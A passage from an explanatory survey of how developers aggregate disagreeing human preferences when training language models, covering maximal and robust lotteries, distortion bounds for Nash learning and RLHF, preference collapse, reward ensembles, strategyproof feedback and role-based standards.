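Maximal lotteries can also replace a leaderboard. Khalaf and colleagues applied them to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), choosing among models instead of responses. The lottery computed from all users' votes gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1, so no cycle affected the top of this ranking.

The users behind that result disagreed with one another. The researchers grouped votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two randomly drawn groups preferred different models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better than Opus 4 Thinking with groups who didn't write in English, though Opus was stronger overall.

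A lottery based on pooled votes can change greatly when each group's share of the votes changes slightly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, 80% of English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If 51% of votes come from English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% do, it picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each and model 2 with probability 1%.

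The researchers propose **robust lotteries**, which maximise the lowest win rate over a range of user mixes. If the mix could be anything from all English to all Spanish, the robust lottery in this example is two-thirds model 1 and one-third model 2. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival in either group, while model 1 alone wins 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. On LMArena, the robust lottery used four models instead of one. It raised the win rate in the worst-served groups on votes held back for testing, and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones.

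### Should a model answer at random?

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness already, so choosing a response by lottery adds nothing new technically. But the answers may now differ in substance, and two people with the same question could get opposite advice. That seems acceptable for a favourite colour or the tone of a poem. It's harder to defend in medicine or law, where people expect the same answer each time.

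The lottery's guarantee also holds only before the draw. In the opening example, no other distribution beats the lottery on average, but once the model has answered, two-thirds of annotators still prefer one particular alternative. A rule such as ranked pairs, described earlier, would at least be predictable. With the 55%, 60% and 65% majorities, it discards the narrowest win, a over b, and always chooses b, even though 55% prefer a to b.

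A lottery also doesn't give minorities a share in proportion to their size. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51% prefer one of two responses, the maximal lottery always picks it, and switches entirely to the other if the majority changes. Liu and colleagues describe Nash learning as able to preserve minority preferences, but it mixes responses because of cycles, not because a minority exists. The KL penalty softens the switch. With two equally likely starting responses and a 51–49 split, the minority's share depends on the size of the penalty, β. The majority's response gets 52.5% at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 0.01.

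### Cost and noise

Nash learning also takes more computation. Nash-MD must generate an opponent's response for each of the policy's responses, and the preference model has to read both. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 calls to a preference model, while scoring them with a reward model takes eight. If the method collects new human judgements during training, those cost money too. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that such training has to seek out informative comparisons instead of relying on whatever the policy happens to produce.

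A cycle in the recorded majorities may not exist in the population. Suppose 52% of the population prefer a to b, 52% prefer b to c, and 54% prefer a to c, so there is no cycle. If 101 different annotators judge each pair, the recorded majorities will still form a cycle about 18% of the time. Ten thousand annotators per pair would almost eliminate these false cycles, but few prompts will ever get that many. A preference model can combine evidence from similar prompts, though it may also learn patterns in the errors.

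Mistaking noise for a cycle does little damage in this example because the three responses are nearly tied. Any lottery over them wins at least 46% of comparisons against a, the true favourite. A larger concern is that Nash learning may not be worth the extra effort if strong cycles are as rare in judgements of chatbot answers as they were in the joke ratings. The case for it would then rest on how it treats Condorcet winners and duplicates, and on its guarantee about average utility. Under the conditions described earlier, an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels can also put a Condorcet winner first.

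## How much average satisfaction is lost by learning from comparisons?

Suppose 30% of annotators get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from response y. The other 70% get 0.2 from y and 0 from x. Everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness η = 5, so an annotator chooses x with probability σ(5(u(x) − u(y))). The minority choose x 99.3% of the time and the majority choose y 73.1% of the time, so y wins 51.4% of comparisons. But the average utility of x is 0.30, and that of y is only 0.14. A developer who chooses y because it wins more comparisons therefore reduces average utility by a factor of 2.1.

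The minority's preference is five times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from 50%. More careful annotators would make this worse. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their mistakes help reveal how strong their preferences are. If nobody ever made a mistake, y would win 70% of comparisons. At η = 1, where people make many mistakes, y wins only 46.6% and the developer would correctly choose x.

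### Distortion

The **distortion** of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses no average utility. Voting theorists introduced the idea in 2006, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang applied it to language model training in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

They require every utility to lie between 0 and 1. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise a response could be worth a million to one annotator and still win few comparisons. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that without one, rankings provide little information about total utility. The limit of 1 is looser than the usual assumptions in voting theory, such as requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1.

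Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

even with infinitely many users. For large η this is about η/2. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves exactly this guarantee. RLHF without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and at least roughly η when η is large. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model. Their formulas give these values:

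| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning (best possible) | RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

These numbers are much better than those in classic voting theory, where people rank alternatives without error. Even the best randomised rule there has a distortion that grows with the square root of the number of alternatives, and the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

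### Why some loss is unavoidable

The proof of the lower limit uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal which response is special. For example, with 100 responses and η = 5, about 2.5% of annotators value one special response at 1 and the other responses at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The size of the minority is chosen so that every pair splits 50/50, which makes the data look the same whichever response is special.

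No method can then do better than picking a response at random. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247 and a random one has 0.0099, a ratio of 2.50. With more responses and a weaker majority preference, the ratio approaches D(5), which is 2.53.

Two linked answers from the same person could in principle reveal the special response. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses every majority comparison. This includes Borda and maximal lotteries, so the links can't help them beat the limit.

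The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens, as described earlier. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curve other than a straight line hides average utility in a similar way. If the curve were straight, the share of comparisons a response wins would give its average advantage exactly.

### Why Nash learning achieves the limit

The logistic curve isn't straight, but it lies between two straight lines. For a utility difference $d$ between 0 and 1,

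$$\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,d \;\le\; \sigma(\eta d)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,d.$$

The upper line touches the curve at zero, and the lower one joins its two ends. At η = 5 their slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. It follows that for any person and any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\sigma\big(5(u(a)-u(b))\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,u(a) - 0.493\,u(b).$$

This follows from the upper line if the person prefers $a$ and from the lower line if they prefer $b$. After averaging over the population, the left side becomes the share of comparisons that $a$ wins, minus a half, and the right side becomes an expression in average utilities.

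A Nash-trained policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy that training could have produced, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $a$ comes from the Nash policy and $b$ from the best one. So 1.25 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least 0.493 times the best policy's, which means the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's.

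This argument works for any starting policy, any limit on KL divergence and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair is sampled sometimes. With a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the starting policy. This is a weak standard when the penalty weight β is large, because the trained policy and all the policies it is compared with are then close to the starting policy.

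The Borda winner has no such guarantee against the best response. We know only that it does at least as well against a random rival, so the proof has to go through the average rival and use the straight lines twice, which squares the factor. The following population, again with η = 5, shows how Borda can do worse than Nash learning:

| Annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
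| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Suppose b makes up 99.9% of the sampled responses. Response a ties with b, while c wins 50.01% of its comparisons with b, so c has the highest Borda score even though a's average utility is 3.4 times as high. But c's lead is so small that at β = 0.1, training would raise its odds relative to a by less than 1%. The full loss appears only when β is so close to zero that the policy is almost unconstrained.

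### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

A limit on KL divergence can stop the policy from producing the top-scoring response, so the order of the others starts to matter. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a case where RLHF does far worse than its unrestricted version ever could. Here is a version with η = 5:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 2.5% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
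| Value to the other 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Comparisons won against c | 3.00% | 3.14% | |

Response a beats b in 71% of their direct comparisons. But if c makes up 99.8% of the sampled responses, nearly all the data on a and b come from comparisons with c, where b does slightly better because the minority reliably choose it over c. The reward model therefore scores b about 0.03 above a.

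This does no harm if the policy can switch to c, which is the best response. But suppose the starting policy almost never produces c, splits its probability evenly between a and b, and can move just far enough to put all its probability on one of them. RLHF then chooses b, although a has 7.8 times b's average utility. The gap grows exponentially with η. At η = 10, if a is worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of 0.016% is enough to put b first, and a then has about 625 times b's average utility.

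This example requires a very strange starting policy. The reward model scores c more than 3 points above b, so RLHF will make c more likely as far as the limit on moving away from the starting policy allows. For the trained policy to put 95% probability on b, the starting probability of c must be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even though c dominates the training data. A language model can easily give one particular long text a probability that low, but it's much harder to imagine it doing so for a whole kind of answer.

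If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing each independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed η. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry formula and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In the worst case, its top model could be far less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

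### The defence of RLHF

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the starting policy produces. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits scores to a set range before the policy is trained. Clipping plausibly helps because it stops a few extreme scores from dominating training when the policy can move only a limited distance from the starting policy.

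Their main bound depends on $B$, an upper limit on the log of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its probability under the starting policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the bound is tight. If the data come from the starting policy itself, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant factor and resolves a question that Gölz and colleagues had left open.

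Because $B$ is a logarithm, a moderate mismatch does little harm. If the largest mismatch is a response that appears in the data five times as often as the starting policy would produce it, $B$ is 1.6. In the example above, $B$ is at least 230. The distortion could grow exponentially with η only if $B$ did too, which would require the ratio of frequencies to grow even faster.

A lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. That seems right for average utility, depending on how developers collect their data. Tang and Feng's experiments trained Llama on its own responses, which keeps the mismatch small. Training on a public dataset of other models' responses could make it large, especially for long texts that the starting policy would almost never write. Bounds stated "up to a constant" can also hide a real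 difference between methods. Distortions of 2η and η/2 are both of order η, but at η = 5 they are 10 and 2.5.

### Linear utilities

The results so far infer intensity from annotators' mistakes. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume that annotators make no mistakes and use the structure of utilities instead. As in the linear models described earlier, each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's $d$ features. The features and weights are non-negative, each response's features sum to 1, and each annotator's weights sum to 1. The paper also assumes that the responses are varied enough to express every annotator's tastes.

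Under these assumptions, distortion can be kept below a bound that depends only on the number of features, however many responses there are. This suits language models, whose possible responses are practically endless. It also means adding duplicates of a response doesn't weaken the bound.

One rule is simple to analyse. For each feature, it selects the response that has the most of that feature as a finalist. Each annotator then votes for their favourite of these (at most $d$) finalists, and the one with the most votes wins. Every annotator gives some feature a weight of at least $1/d$, and some finalist has at least $1/d$ of that feature, so each annotator's favourite finalist gives them a utility of at least $1/d^2$. The winner is the favourite of at least $1/d$ of the annotators, so its average utility is at least $1/d^3$. No response can have an average utility above 1, so the distortion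 is at most $d^3$.

Rules that choose at random do much better:

| | Lower limit for any rule | Best guarantee found |
|---|---|---|
| Single winner, features known | order $d^2$ | order $d^3$ |
| Random choice, features known | order $\sqrt{d}$ | order $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Random choice, features unknown | order $\sqrt{d}$ | order $d$ |

With probability 1/2, the best random rule draws from small sets of responses, chosen so that few annotators prefer any one outside response to everything in the set. Otherwise, it draws from a mixture that gives every annotator a satisfaction of at least $1/d$ on average, where $d$ is the number of features. Its distortion is at most $2\sqrt{d}$. This bound is about 6 for 10 features, but for an embedding of 1,000 numbers it is about 63, which is too weak to be of much use.

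Ge and colleagues also give algorithms that calculate the worst loss consistent with a particular set of votes and find the choice that minimises it. They tested these on film ratings and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. The worst possible loss fell as the number of features increased, even though the theoretical limits rise with more features. These calculations may be more useful to a developer than a general guarantee that covers the worst possible population, because they use the annotators' actual votes.

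### From worst cases to real populations

The worst cases above all involve near-ties and a small group with strong preferences that the comparisons barely show. Losses shrink when people agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that under Bradley–Terry choices, a policy that no other beats on average falls short of the best average utility by at most

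$$\big(D(\eta)-1\big)\times\big(\text{average utility of everyone's own favourite} - \text{best average utility}\big).$$

If people's satisfaction with their own favourite response averages 0.85 and the best single response averages 0.80, the Nash policy averages at least 0.72 at η = 5. The best single response is therefore better by a factor of at most 1.11, compared with the general limit of 2.53.

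They also measured distortion using ratings as utilities. One dataset has 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" With comparisons simulated at η = 4, Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group was 1.27 on the coffees and 1.32 on the answers. The general limit of 2.07 at η = 4 applies only to the whole population, not to each group within it.

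So real losses may be well below the worst case, at least on these two small menus. But when the simulated coffee drinkers made no mistakes, Nash learning did worse for the worst-served group than serving the four coffees at random, with a distortion of 1.28 compared with 1.12. These experiments didn't include RLHF, so they can't show whether its weaker guarantee matters in practice.

The guarantees also depend on η, which nobody has measured for chatbot responses. Gölz and colleagues get η = 4.6 by assuming that people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. The 12% error rate estimated earlier from PRISM-X would give η = 2 if a typical pair of responses were as far apart as the best and worst possible. If a typical pair differs by only 0.3 on the utility scale, the same error rate implies η = 6.6 and a limit of 3.3. A value between 4 and 10 seems plausible,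 but η could be much higher if the scale must include dangerous answers that almost nobody would choose.

### Can we compare utilities between people?

Average utility is meaningful only if a utility of 0.2 for one person can be compared with a utility of 1 for another. *The Sign Estimator* argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up utilities. But it notes that its utilities describe preferences between outcomes that are certain, while the theorem behind this argument concerns preferences between gambles. How consistently someone chooses one answer over another need not match how much risk they would take to get the answer they prefer.

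Distortion also depends on where the utility scale places zero. In the opening example, we could replace every utility $u$ with $0.5 + 0.5u$ and double η to 10. Everyone would choose with the same probabilities as before, and x would still be better on average. But the averages would be 0.65 and 0.57, so the loss factor would fall from 2.1 to 1.14, while the general limit would rise from 2.53 to 5.00. A ratio of average utilities is informative only if zero has a definite meaning, such as the utility of a response that is no better than no answer.

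A more serious problem is that the model assumes the same choice sharpness for everyone, so it treats inconsistent choices as weak preferences. The 70% in the opening example choose y over x only 73% of the time, so the model estimates that y is worth just 0.2 to them. Perhaps they care as much as the minority but read less carefully. If y is worth 1 to them and their choice sharpness is 1, they choose y exactly as often as before. The average utility is then 0.70 for y and 0.30 for x, so the majority's choice is the right one.

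Asking the same people again wouldn't settle this, since both descriptions give each person the same choice probabilities. Response times might settle it. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, a majority that was careful but nearly indifferent would take 25 times as long to decide, on average, as one that was careless but cared a great deal.

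## Should the result be one model, a mixture or several?

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores A higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the starting policy produces the two equally often, training with β = 1 gives a policy that produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the annotators' split. Optimisation with β = 0.1 raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy produces A 98% of the time even though the reward model captured the split correctly.

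In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) called the extreme case **preference collapse** and showed that the starting policy can also cause it. With β = 1, the trained policy's odds are the starting odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. If the starting policy produces B 99 times as often as A, the trained policy produces A only 1.5% of the time even though most annotators prefer it, so collapse can suppress majority preferences as well as minority ones.

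They sampled pairs of responses from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length caused this, because the probability of a text tends to shrink exponentially as it gets longer. But this also makes the comparison hard to interpret. If a model gives A's advice 60% of the time, in 6,000 equally likely wordings, and B's advice 40% of the time, in 40 equally likely wordings, it has the right split between the two, yet each wording of A's advice is 100 times less likely than each wording of B's.

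### Matching the annotators' split

To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The solution makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the policy reproduces the reward model's 60/40 split whatever the starting policy was. It is the ordinary RLHF solution with β = 1 and a starting policy that treats every possible text alike. Unfortunately, most possible texts are nonsense. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token it writes.)

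They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On pairs of responses, the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. A divergence of 1.57 is still a poor match. A policy would have the same divergence if it always chose the response in a pair to which the reward model assigned a 21% probability.

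Matching a reward model also copies its mistakes about duplicates. With ten rewordings of B, A's share falls to 13%, as in the earlier logit example.

In later work, Xiao and colleagues set out three criteria for the distribution that reward scores imply at β = 1 with an even start:

- **Preference matching:** if some distribution reproduces the split on every pair, training should return it. Such a distribution exists exactly when Bradley–Terry fits the annotators.
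- **Preference equivalence:** if two responses play interchangeable roles in the annotators' rankings, they should get equal probability. In a symmetric three-way cycle, each response gets a third.
- **Group preference matching:** divide the annotators into groups that a single set of scores can describe, find each group's matching distribution, and average these in proportion to group size.

Reward training meets the criteria for matching and equivalence but fails the one for group matching. In the example with five annotators, three rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A, so group matching requires 60% A and 40% B. The fitted scores give 38% A, 51% B and 11% C, although no annotator ranks C first.

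Xiao and colleagues prove that the group distribution doesn't depend on how we draw the groups. This holds only if the scores describe each group's whole rankings, not just its pairwise preferences. If half of a group ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and the other half ranks c ≻ b ≻ a, every pair splits evenly, which would suggest a third for each response. Treating the halves as separate groups gives 50% a and 50% c. When the scores do describe whole rankings, the group distribution is each response's share of first choices. A policy could achieve it by picking an annotator at random and giving that person's favourite response, which voting theorists call **random dictatorship**.

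### Estimating first choices from pairs

Pairwise data don't determine first-choice shares. The two opposed camps in the last example produce the same pairwise proportions as a population in which all six rankings are equally common, but the first-choice shares differ.

Pairs do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ prefers it to each rival, so the share of people with that favourite can't exceed $y$'s worst pairwise result. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit:

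$$c(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{c(y)}{\sum_z c(z)}.$$

For the five annotators, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These add up to 100%, so the policy matches the annotators' first choices. When a population splits evenly on every pair of three responses, each limit is 50% and the policy gives each response a third. That matches the first choices of the population with all six rankings, but not those of the population with two opposed camps.

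The method guarantees every response at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the limits. No method based on pairs can guarantee much more in the worst case. Kim and colleagues show that, with ten responses, none can guarantee every favourite more than a fifth of its first-choice share. Their method also has the duplicate problem. If 60% prefer A to B and to a near-copy of B, the limits are 60%, 40% and 40%, and A's probability falls to 43%, as it does under logit.

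Proportionality conflicts with majority rule by definition, since a proportional policy can't always produce the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with higher limits. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, they compared each method's choices with films drawn at random:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Smallest ratio of probability to first-choice share |
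|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, strongest shift to the leader | 77.8% | 0 |

Giving every favourite at least about half of its proportional share therefore lowered the win rate by 18 points. Results for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear. On artificial questions about favourite colours, the method won 62% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 86%, and the smallest ratio rose only from 0 to 0.09. On ordinary prompts with simulated preferences about style, the method won 84.0% and DPO won 84.8%, with ratios of 0.50 and 0.38 respectively. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in this test, which added noise.

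### Several reward functions

Developers can also keep the disagreement in the reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits several reward functions, each with a weight. The ensemble is **pairwise calibrated** if, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share. For the five annotators, two functions are enough, one that ranks A ≻ B ≻ C with weight 0.6 and one that ranks B ≻ C ≻ A with weight 0.4.

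Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for one prompt, but a small ensemble can come close. Suppose we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first of two responses, the ensemble's estimate of $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward functions therefore keep the typical error to at most about 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

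Developers never see annotators' reward functions, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble in steps. They train one reward model on the share of annotators who chose each response, train the next on the remaining error, and reweight the whole ensemble after each addition. The method needs several labels per pair of responses, but not the annotators' identities.

The method was tested with eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human labels and one with labels from other reward models. Ensembles of two to four had a lower error on new prompts than any single ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six. This shows that several rankings describe annotators better than one does, but the experiment didn't compare the ensemble with an ordinary reward model's probabilities. That omission weakens the result because an ordinary reward model can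 also do better than a single ranking. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a single ranking that puts A first predicts that everyone does, which gives a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 60% exactly by scoring A slightly higher than B.

The functions also need not correspond to real groups. Many different ensembles give the same pairwise results, and calibration treats mistakes as opinions. If everyone agrees on which response is better but marks the wrong one 12% of the time, a calibrated ensemble must put 12% of its weight on functions that prefer the worse response.

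Some functions may represent views that most people would strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers, but the guarantee is loose. Even if developers start with a perfect ensemble and remove only the functions that disagree with annotators more than five times as often as the best possible function does, the typical error could be 25 points.

Developers would then train one policy for each function. They could show users an answer from every policy, combine the answers into one, choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of policies small, partly to limit cost and partly to avoid echo chambers. Full personalisation adapts the model to each user, often by learning a short list of numbers from a few of that user's choices.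 In a 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### What each aim gives up

Besides proportionality, another way to protect a minority is to focus on the worst-served group. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to maximise that group's satisfaction. It is one of several methods that fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators, so it needs known groups or enough linked answers to infer them. The final step of EM-DPO, described earlier, is similar but minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far the result falls short of what would suit that group best.

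Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other 40% get 1 from B and 0 from A. A compromise, C, gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 0.3.

| Aim | Best policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority support | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average benefit | Always C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Proportionality | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
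| Protecting the worst-off group | C 62.5%, B 37.5% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If annotators choose without error, both reward training and Nash learning favour A here. The proportional policy has the lowest average satisfaction because it leaves out the compromise and draws responses regardless of who is asking, so a user from the minority gets A 60% of the time. Since a proportional mixture satisfies the average user less than always giving A would, the case for it has to rest on fairness or the value of varied output.

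Protecting the worst-off group ignores group size. If the minority made up 1% of people instead of 40%, the policy in the bottom row would be the same, even though always giving C would have an average utility of 0.89. The result also depends on who defines the groups. Both this aim and average benefit require utilities that we can compare between people, while majority support and proportionality need only people's rankings.

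### Letting the user choose

If a chatbot could show both A and B, everyone in this example would get a utility of 1. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* studies how well a model can do by offering $k$ responses and letting the user pick. It proves that some policy, sampled $k$ times independently, can guarantee that at least $k/(k+1)$ of users like one of the responses at least as much as any single response from a rival model. This guarantee, which is 67% for two responses, 80% for four and 90% for nine, is the best any method can give in general.

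A game with $k+1$ players shows why this is possible. Each player submits one response, and a player wins if a random user strictly prefers their response to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium, everyone plays the same policy, so each player wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and no player can do better by switching to another policy. So whatever one player submits, the user likes at least one of the other $k$ responses as much or more with probability at least $k/(k+1)$.

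A policy that is best for one response can be a poor choice for several. Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, and 60% of users prefer A while 40% prefer B. The equilibrium policy for two samples produces A about 55% of the time and satisfies 88% of users whether a rival offers A or B. Nash learning always produces A, so it satisfies only 60% of users against a rival that offers B, however many samples it draws.

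Independent sampling is still wasteful, because the two samples are often the same. Only 76% of users see their favourite, whereas everyone would if the model always offered one of each. The paper argues for independent samples because a policy over sets of responses is harder to train and slower to run, and has no better worst-case guarantee. For a particular population, a well-chosen set can do better, as in the earlier example of correlated tastes.

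Copies of a single response can sometimes meet the guarantee. Under Plackett–Luce, every copy gets its own random utility, so at least one of four copies beats an equally good rival 80% of the time. The guarantee requires different responses only if a user values identical copies equally.

The November 2026 version of the paper extends the theory to a broad class of random utility models and to rivals that also draw several responses. If the rival draws $\ell$ independent samples from one policy, the guarantee becomes $k/(k+\ell)$. The paper also gives a training method that converges without storing old policies, though the proof doesn't give a rate. There are no experiments with language models yet. Users may not want to read several long answers, and choosing one for them automatically would introduce errors.

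### Annotators who misreport

Some annotators may lie about their preferences to gain more influence over the result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings and nobody can ever gain by lying, it must either follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed alternatives. Random dictatorship avoids this restriction by choosing the voter at random, and nobody gains by hiding their favourite. But it requires knowing each annotator's favourite, which, as shown above, pairwise data can't reveal.

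Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to reward learning, assuming that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that annotators can gain by misreporting under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average reward. Under the second method, one dishonest annotator can make the policy almost as bad as possible.

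For example, if nine annotators value accuracy at +1 and a tenth values it at −1, the average weight on accuracy is 0.8. Nobody cares about emoji, but the only inaccurate response contains them. The tenth annotator could attack the average by consistently choosing responses with emoji, as if they valued emoji at 20. The average weight on emoji would then be 2, and the inaccurate response would score −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the accurate one.

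Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any method that never rewards lying can achieve only $1/k$ of the best average utility in the worst case. For example, ten annotators might each have a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, while all ten value another response at 0.99. Choosing one annotator's favourite then gives an average utility of 0.1, about a tenth of what the shared response would give.

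One proposed compromise estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, using cautious estimates where there is little data. In the emoji example, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for emoji, so the attack fails. The method assumes that policies can vary each feature independently. It also requires knowing which annotator made each comparison and having many comparisons from each annotator. The possible gain from lying shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. One term in the bound on lost utility also grows with the number of annotators unless each of them answers more questions.

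If 60% of annotators want more of a feature and 40% want less, the median follows the 60%, however strongly the others feel. Kim and colleagues instead limit how far a group can exaggerate its size. Under their rule, a group with a share $w$ of the population can't push its favourite above a probability of $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting. This limit is loose for small groups, since 10% of annotators could in principle reach 55%. In the film experiment, the average gain from manipulation was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under one version of their method.

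A paid contractor who labels a tiny part of the data probably has little incentive to lie, but an organised group that gives feedback through a public product could have more.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the goal all these methods share. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and don't show which wishes a system ought to satisfy. They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

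A single model seems right for some questions. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, a model shouldn't give that dose 40% of the time, and offering it as one of several choices isn't much better. Halpern and colleagues accept a version of this point for their own method, saying that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's opinions.

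But people also disagree about standards. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that even a written constitution for AI comes from combining people's preferences over principles. Role-based standards could narrow the problem, for example by ruling out the wrong dose while letting the user choose how blunt the answer is. The people negotiating these standards would still need a way to decide when they can't agree.
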